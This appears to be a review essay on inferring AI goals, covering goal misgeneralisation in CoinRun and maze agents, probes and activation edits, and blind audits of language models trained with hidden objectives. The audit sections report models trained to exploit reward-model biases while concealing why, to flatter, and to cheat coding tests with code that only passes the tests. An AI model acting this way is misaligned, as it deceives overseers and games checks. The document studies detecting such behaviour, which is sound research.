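Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they later put it in random places, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

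Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level, so training on that reward could not teach the agent to prefer one to the other. An observer using inverse reinforcement learning faces a similar ambiguity. Langosco and colleagues found the same kind of failure in three other tasks.

| Task | What earned the reward | What was special about training | What the agent did in the test |
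|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reaching a coin | The coin was always at the right-hand end | Ran to the right-hand end |
| Maze, first version | Reaching a piece of cheese | The cheese was always in the top right corner | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze, second version | Reaching a yellow line | The target was always both yellow and a line | Usually chose a yellow gem over a red line (89% of trials) |
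| Keys and chests | Opening chests, each of which uses up a key | There were twice as many chests as keys | Collected keys it had no use for |

An agent can collect a randomly placed coin without looking for it. In the paper *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent also kept moving right after passing the coin, so it probably collected most of its coins just because they were on its route.

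More varied training reduces the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents learned to collect coins anywhere if the training coins were spread over the rightmost fifth of the level. But in both cases the researchers already knew which two goals they needed to tell apart.

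The CoinRun agent's internal estimates of reward are a misleading guide to its goal. The agent had two parts, an actor that chose moves and a critic that guided the actor's training by estimating how much reward to expect. The critic's estimate was highest next to the end wall, and whether a coin was present made no discernible difference to it. That pattern would suggest that the agent was trying to reach the wall. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the character went straight through it all 114 times it got there, so its behaviour fits "go right" better than "reach the wall".

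They also proposed a way to distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from one with no goal at all. They calculate how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal:

p_agent(path) = Σ p(path | R) · p(R)

where the sum runs over a list of possible goals R and p(R) is the prior probability of each. They compare this with the path's probability under a similar average over fixed rules for choosing moves. They tried it in a small grid world where each square was a possible goal. For an agent that kept heading for the goal's old position, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was pursuing something. For an agent that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere, the probability was 0.07. The calculation soon becomes intractable in larger worlds, and the researchers say that it is hard to choose sensible prior probabilities for goals.

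### From the training objective to behaviour

Researchers can also reason in the opposite direction, from a known training objective to behaviour. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) call this the teleological approach in *Embers of Autoregression*. Their biological example is Clark's nutcracker, a bird that hides thousands of seeds each year and has to find them months later. It does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a related bird that depends much less on hidden seeds.

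McCoy and colleagues reasoned that because language models learn mostly by predicting the next word, they should do better when the correct answer is probable text, even in tasks where probability is irrelevant. In 2023 they tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97 per cent of the time when the result was a probable sentence, but only 53 per cent when it was improbable. With a simple cipher, its accuracy was 51 per cent for probable messages and 13 per cent for improbable ones. Familiar tasks were also easier. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the answer wrong when the numbers were 7/5 and 31.

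OpenAI's next kind of model, o1, was also trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that an early version did much better than GPT-4, especially on unfamiliar tasks. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable messages to 92 per cent for the most probable, and it used more reasoning on improbable ones. McCoy and colleagues concluded that anyone making such predictions has to consider every kind of training a model has received.

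The objective alone is not enough to make these predictions. Someone who knew only that the CoinRun agent was rewarded for collecting coins would have wrongly expected it to look for coins. McCoy and colleagues count a system's training examples and architecture, as well as its objective, as parts of the problem that shaped it.

Traces of a training objective also don't show that a system is pursuing that objective as a goal. McCoy and colleagues compare these traces to human back pain, which some biologists attribute partly to a body plan that evolved for walking on four legs. Back pain doesn't mean that a person is trying to walk on all fours. Similarly, GPT-4's mistakes when asked to decode a message don't show that it was trying to write probable text.

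### A language model in a grid world

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined tests of behaviour with probes. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose internal activity anyone can record. They gave the model a grid as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, its position and a goal square, G, and told it to reach G in as few steps as possible, choosing one move at a time. The 300 grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from completely open to maze-like.

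The model chose optimal moves less often on larger grids and grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. In another version, a locked door blocked the way, and the model always fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal.

When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. They suggest the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. The instructions, which explained at length how to use keys, may also have contributed.

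#### The map in the model's activity

Arghal and colleagues trained probes to find out how the model represented the grid, using its activity at the end of the prompt, before it began to reason. A probe received this activity and the coordinates of one square, and predicted what was on that square. Repeating this for every square produced a map. A nonlinear probe identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly, with a best result of 75.7 per cent on 11-by-11 grids. A linear probe identified 39.1 per cent on the same grids. The nonlinear probe's maps usually included the true position of the goal, but they also marked several neighbouring squares as the goal and often missed walls.

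Arghal and colleagues took the gap between the probes as a sign that the model encodes its map nonlinearly, but the linear probe had little chance of succeeding. It received the coordinates as two numbers, so on any one grid it could only assign each label to a single unbroken block of squares. It could not predict a border of walls around an open space, however clearly the activity encoded one. A separate linear probe for each square would have been a fairer test.

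They next tested whether the model's mistakes would have been good moves on the decoded map. They placed the agent and the goal on their most probable squares, worked out the best moves, and compared these with the model's moves. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the true grid were optimal on the decoded map. If the decoded map matches the one the model used to choose its moves, more than half of its mistakes came from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

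But the true grid predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did. Averaged over the grid sizes, 86.9 per cent of moves were optimal on the true grid and 82.5 per cent on the decoded map. At these rates, in 1,000 moves the map would explain about 76 of 131 mistakes but wrongly count about 120 correct moves as mistakes. Some moves must also match the map by chance, because there are only four possible moves and often two are equally good.

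Arghal and colleagues think the decoded map does worse because they reduced a blurry map to one position for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the true grid did. This is weak support for their explanation, because any move is more likely to fit when there are more candidates.

#### Plans and interventions

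To look for plans, they trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves at once. Their best decoder got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time from activity before the model reasoned, and 66.5 per cent from activity afterwards. For sequences of five or more moves, the earlier activity was more informative, but the decoder got all of the first five right in only 7.3 per cent of cases. Random guessing would succeed 0.1 per cent of the time, but a decoder that knew only the rough direction of the goal would also beat that, because routes often continue in a straight line.

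Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the model used the information they had decoded. They replaced some of its activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere, so that a different move was best. The model's move never changed in 456 attempts at replacing activity in one layer, but it always changed when they replaced activity in every layer at once.

They suggest that the relevant information is spread across layers. But replacing the activity for the grid's symbols in every layer is almost the same as showing the model a different grid, and replacing it for the last symbol before the answer is close to copying in the other grid's answer. So the successful interventions don't show that the decoded map guides the model's moves.

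On beliefs, the probes show fairly convincingly that the model's activity carries a rough map, but not that the model acts on it. On plans, they show that the next move is readable, with only faint traces of later ones. They reveal little about the model's goal, because a model instructed to avoid G would also need to track G's location. The comparison with the decoded map doesn't test the goal either, because the researchers assumed that the model was trying to reach G when they worked out its best moves.

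### Edits that redirected an agent

Researchers have had more success with interventions on smaller networks. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In its training mazes, the cheese was always within a 5-by-5 area in the top right corner. In new mazes, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. Three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the fork between the two routes, predicted with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese. Always guessing that it would reach the cheese would have been right 71.4 per cent of the time. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network pursues more than one goal, depending on the context.

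A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activity laid out like the maze. In 11 of these channels, the activity followed the position of the cheese. Raising one of the layer's 32,768 values often made the agent go to the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

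Mini and colleagues also tested whether the channels mattered because of the cheese, by replacing the activity in all 11 with activity from another maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place. This difference links most of the effect to what the channels represent, which suggests they are not just a way to steer the network.

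The edits changed something closer to a belief than a goal. A network that goes where the edited activity indicates is still heading for cheese, but is wrong about where the cheese is. Mini and colleagues also subtracted the activity associated with the presence of cheese, which made the network less likely to go to the cheese. This often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network, though it could look like removing a desire.

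#### Plans for pushing boxes

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict from an agent's activations which way it would next push a box off each square. These directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The decoded routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait before its first move, as expected if it was using the time to plan.

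Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. To make the agent represent the long route instead, they modified its activity by adding the patterns that the probes had learned.

| Edit to the last layer | Success with the probes' patterns | Success with random patterns of similar strength |
|---|---|---|
| Send the agent itself the long way | 98.8% | 27.8% |
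| Make it push a box the long way | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read the plans of a similar network without probes. Many channels each represented one direction, and high activity at a square meant that a box there would later move that way. Erasing the stored activity of all 59 channels that held paths reduced the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the 37 other channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference. Editing the channels for box movements changed the move as intended 86.3 per cent of the time.

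They also worked out part of how the network plans. Its connections extend paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative activity spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, so another route can take over. Taufeeque and colleagues then strengthened the connections that extend paths, which enabled a network trained on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 level.

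This is better evidence about a goal than the decoded map of a grid, because it shows how the network uses the information. It plans backwards from the targets. But editing a plan shows only that the network follows its plans. To find out whether it pursues the targets themselves or something that always accompanied them in training, researchers would need levels that separate the two, as Langosco and colleagues had for the coin.

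### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Competing explanations may pass the same intervention test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check huge numbers of possible explanations. Their first network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR.

One study first looked for circuits, which are parts of a network that give the right answers on their own, and found 85. It then tried to interpret each circuit's units as logic gates and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

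Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for units that behaved like its variables. Suppose one variable records whether both inputs are 1. The researchers copy the activity of the matching units from a case where this is true into a case where it is false. If the explanation is correct, the network's output should change exactly as the algorithm's would. They tried two rival algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to match them to the network that passed every such test, including some for each algorithm.

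The median number of circuit interpretations was 38 in networks with two units per hidden layer and 910,000 in networks with five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. This fits Cao and Yamins's argument that harder tasks leave fewer solutions, though many interpretations remained.

XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. But Méloux and colleagues also found the problem in one larger network, which distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s. It had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that large language models may be different, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in them needs to show why.

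Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that each network does have one true explanation, made up of the computations it performs on its learned representations. A faithful explanation must match the network's activity at every layer as well as its outputs. This standard is stricter than the ones Méloux and colleagues tested, and could rule out many circuits that omit part of the network. But it would still identify only an algorithm, which can serve different goals.

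### Why goals are easier to attribute to animals

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, consider goals because whether a language model is strategically deceiving someone depends on what it believes and wants. They point out that an observer can often work out an agent's beliefs, desires or actions from the other two.

Observers can usually guess an animal's desires, because feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating explain most of what animals do. If a hungry dog walks past an unattended sandwich, they can infer that the dog probably hasn't noticed it. Nobody has a similar list of desires for language models. Smith and colleagues consider "reduce training loss" as a candidate, but they doubt that a model would have this drive, just as animals don't think about maximising their genetic fitness. When beliefs and desires are both uncertain,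 many combinations of the two fit the same actions.

A model that goes out of its way to collect a useless key may value keys, or it may mistakenly believe there is a locked door ahead. Its behavior is the same in both cases. A probe for locked doors might help distinguish these explanations, if the model uses the information the probe detects.

Language models also have less stable beliefs than animals. A change of prompt can alter what a model seems to believe, and it is hard to tell whether the belief has changed or the model is playing a role. In an ordinary conversation, a model only produces text, so an observer can't check its words against its actions. Smith and colleagues suggest that models that write software or operate tools may be better subjects, since their actions can contradict what they say.

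They still think it can be useful to attribute beliefs and goals to models. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they hold that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief predicts its behaviour. On this view, some questions about beliefs may have no definite answer. If someone says they left their keycard at home, there may be no fact about whether they believe it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. A goal could be indefinite in the same way. If so, Rajcic and Søgaard's difficulty in deciding exactly what a mouse wants would be less worrying.

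Méloux and colleagues describe a similar reply to their own results, that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network well enough for their purposes. An engineer who can reliably redirect a Sokoban agent by editing its path channels may not care whether another description of those channels would work equally well.

This reply is reasonable if the explanations have passed tests in the conditions where people will rely on them. Such tests require cases where the remaining explanations make different predictions, as with the mouse and the yellow cheese. Researchers only had to move one object to create such a case in CoinRun, but with a language model they first have to guess which goals its training failed to distinguish.

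## Blind audits of models with a planted objective

When researchers can't tell which objective a language model acquired in training, one team can instead train a model to have an objective they chose. Auditors who don't know the objective then try to find it, and the first team can mark their answers right or wrong, which nobody can do for a brain. Tests on microprocessors and vision networks also used systems with known workings, but they measured whether researchers could recover a mechanism or an architecture rather than an objective.

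The best-known game of this kind comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks and colleagues (2025). Developers often train language models on scores from a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people will prefer. Reward models have biases, and Marks and colleagues wanted a language model that would knowingly exploit those biases. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), describes the training. A version of Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model, first learned from synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why.

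The other five biases served as a check. A model that aimed for high scores should exploit every bias it had read about, including these five, whereas one that had only picked up 47 habits would have no reason to. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the procedure with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Training made the model exploit the held-out biases more often, as well as those it had practised. This is good evidence that it learned something more general than a list of habits. But the documents may also have taught the model how AI systems tend to behave, and it could pass the check by acting out that description without aiming for high scores. The answer key records the objective the trainers meant to instil, which may not be exactly the one the model pursues.

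### What the auditors relied on

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the hidden objective. Four teams are too few to compare methods, and a team that knows the answer can't repeat the audit. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic therefore replaced the people with AI agents, which could question the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity. A single agent succeeded in 13 per cent of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. These rates may be too high, because Anthropic had also used the same audit to develop the agents.

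Searching the data and examining internal features were both key to winning, but they were not independent. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, the kind of tool that also picked out semantic features in GPT2-XL. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the documents about the Oxford study. Auditors usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. If those texts include a document about the invented study, the auditor has found direct evidence of the objective. The autoencoder may then have served mostly as a way to search the documents, and the auditor would have inferred the objective more from the model's training history than from its activity.

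Questioning gave only occasional clues. Marks and colleagues found that 1.2 per cent of samples revealed something about reward-model biases when the model wrote the user's side of a conversation, compared with 11.4 per cent when it completed a text about "the assistant". In the replication, both rates were close to zero.

The replication found a clue in the model's internal activity without a specially trained autoencoder. One feature was active both when the model exploited several quite different biases and when it processed the documents describing them, which suggests a shared mechanism. But in the original Llama model, the same feature responded mainly to scientific and technical text. The researchers found the feature by examining prompts from their own training set, and they don't know whether it would have helped an auditor who didn't already know the planted objective.

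### Reading the objective without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to remove the dependence on training data. Their natural language autoencoder uses two copies of the model under audit. One turns a pattern of activity into a short text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from that text. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The team trained the autoencoder on ordinary text that included none of the Oxford documents, then gave it to an auditing agent.

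Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents using these autoencoders found the hidden motivation in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts without access to the training data. Agents without them succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read the explanations of the model's activity, which described the behaviour as a known reward-model bias.

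This is the most direct case of auditors finding a planted objective from internal activity, but the researchers' knowledge of the answer helped. They used a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. At a later layer, the explanations mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The two copies also started from the weights of the audited model, which had been trained on the Oxford documents. Some of the explanations may therefore have come from what the copies had learned about the study, with the activity serving as a prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the tool could add inferences that the activity doesn't contain. It also sometimes invents details about the text the model is processing.

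Under the marking scheme, an agent won if it established that the model knew of its biases as a documented phenomenon. But a model could know about a bias and exhibit it without pursuing a high score, just as a student who knows that examiners like long answers may write long answers simply for enjoyment.

When the right data were available, searching them worked better. Agents that could search only the collection containing the Oxford documents often found them almost at once, and the new tool gave them no benefit. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they concentrated on the later stages of training. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that training the tool improved performance on all their auditing tests at first, but that extended training could make performance on some of them worse.

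### Success rates across training methods

Testing a tool on a single planted objective can't show how well it works in general. *AuditBench* contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An auditing agent had ten guesses at each model's behaviour. It succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with conversation alone. The best tools used another model to generate many varied prompts, and raised the rate to between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent.

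The value of tools that read or alter internal activity depended on how the researchers had trained the model.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training to conceal it | Average effect of five internal tools on success |
|---|---|---|
| From documents describing it | Weaker | Rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| From example conversations | Weaker | Stayed at about 34% |
| From documents describing it | Stronger | Fell by 3.5 percentage points |
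| From example conversations | Stronger | Fell by 3.8 percentage points |

In one favourable case, a model trained on documents was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with conversation and 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activity. In a less favourable case, a model cheated on programming problems by writing code that only passed the tests. The autoencoder found features for the format of such problems, but these didn't show what the model was doing with them, and the agents didn't work out that it was cheating.

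Many of the 14 behaviours are also closer to habits than to objectives. An auditor who discovers that a model always flatters people has found part of the function the model computes, but still has to explain what the flattery is for.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured more precisely how much examining a model's internal activity adds to questioning it. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using hidden rules that depended on one to four of ten listed facts. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some learned no explanation. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

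| What the model learned to explain | Ten decisions only | With the model's explanation | With the best internal tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true rule | 73.0% | 81.8% | 79.4% |
| Nothing | 75.0% | 76.4% | 79.7% |
| A false rule | 75.0% | 73.1% | 78.7% |

Internal activity was therefore most useful when the model's own account was missing or false. Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what any tool can add. For an ideal predictor,

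gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where Y is the model's decision on a new case X, and W is the tool's output. I is the information, in nats, that W gives about Y to someone who already has the observed decisions D and the explanation V. If W adds 0.02 nats (about 0.03 bits), accuracy can rise by at most 10 percentage points. A tool that only repeats what the model would have said adds nothing.

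The best tool estimated how much each fact affected the model's decision. Whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule explained about 56 per cent of the variance in this tool's scores, but only 2 per cent for the logit lens, which translates intermediate activity into words. In the logit lens's scores, 47 per cent of the variance depended simply on which fact was being scored. The logit lens mostly detected what the model represented, whether or not the model used it to decide.

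### Whether planted objectives resemble acquired ones

Some planted objectives are very easy to recognise from their features. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to promote an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse. The texts that most activated the relevant features contained phrases such as "signature mousse cakes", and suppressing those features eliminated the behaviour. But the researchers found the features by comparing prompts that triggered the objective with prompts that didn't, and an auditor who didn't know the objective couldn't do that.

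In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether the method of planting makes a difference. They used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The evidence inside the networks still varied greatly with the method. Activation oracles led to the right answer in 41.1 per cent of tests on average, but in only 10.8 per cent when the researchers blended the quirk into the model's ordinary training, which is more realistic, and 16.3 per cent when the model acquired it by imitating another trained model.

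But artificial training doesn't always make an objective easier to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 models from that collection. The logit lens revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76), so crude training may also hide the quirk it plants. They then audited 163 models with planted medical biases. All three internal tools they tried helped expose a bias about race, but one made a bias about age harder to find.

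A more direct test uses behaviour that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of unexpected responses and looked for their causes by editing the prompts. In one case, a model said that a piece of code produced numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters called "max" and "min". An AI agent then had to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. Activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders had all helped in earlier audits, but here none made the agent's predictions better than reading the conversation alone.

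Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted quirk stands out because it appears in the model's activity but not in the prompt. The cause of a natural mistake is usually already in the prompt, and the tools rarely identify it as the cause. Descriptions from the natural language autoencoder explicitly linked cause and behaviour for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that mattered.

This is a serious warning against assuming that success on planted quirks will carry over, but a misleading parameter name isn't a goal. A goal acquired in ordinary training could also influence many conversations without appearing in the prompts, and might stand out for the same reason as a planted one. It would probably be harder to put into words, though. The Oxford documents gave the model a description of its motive before further training made it act on that motive. Ordinary training supplies no such description.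 The agent in CoinRun, for example, learned to run to the right without being given any description of that goal. Success rates for planted objectives are therefore more likely to overestimate than underestimate success on acquired ones.

### Auditors who know there is something to find

An auditor in these games also knows that something is hidden in the model. Every model in *AuditBench* has a planted behaviour, and the agent succeeds if any one of its ten guesses is right. One tool altered the models' activity to make them more honest, but their answers then often included confessions to faults they didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent.

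Outside the game, an audit's usefulness also depends on how often it reports a hidden objective in a model that has none. Suppose one model in 100 has a hidden objective, and an audit correctly identifies it 42 per cent of the time. If the audit also raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of the models without one, only about 4 per cent of its reports will be correct. With the same success rate but a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, about 30 per cent will be correct. To estimate the false-alarm rate, researchers would have to include unaltered models in the game without telling the auditors which ones they were.
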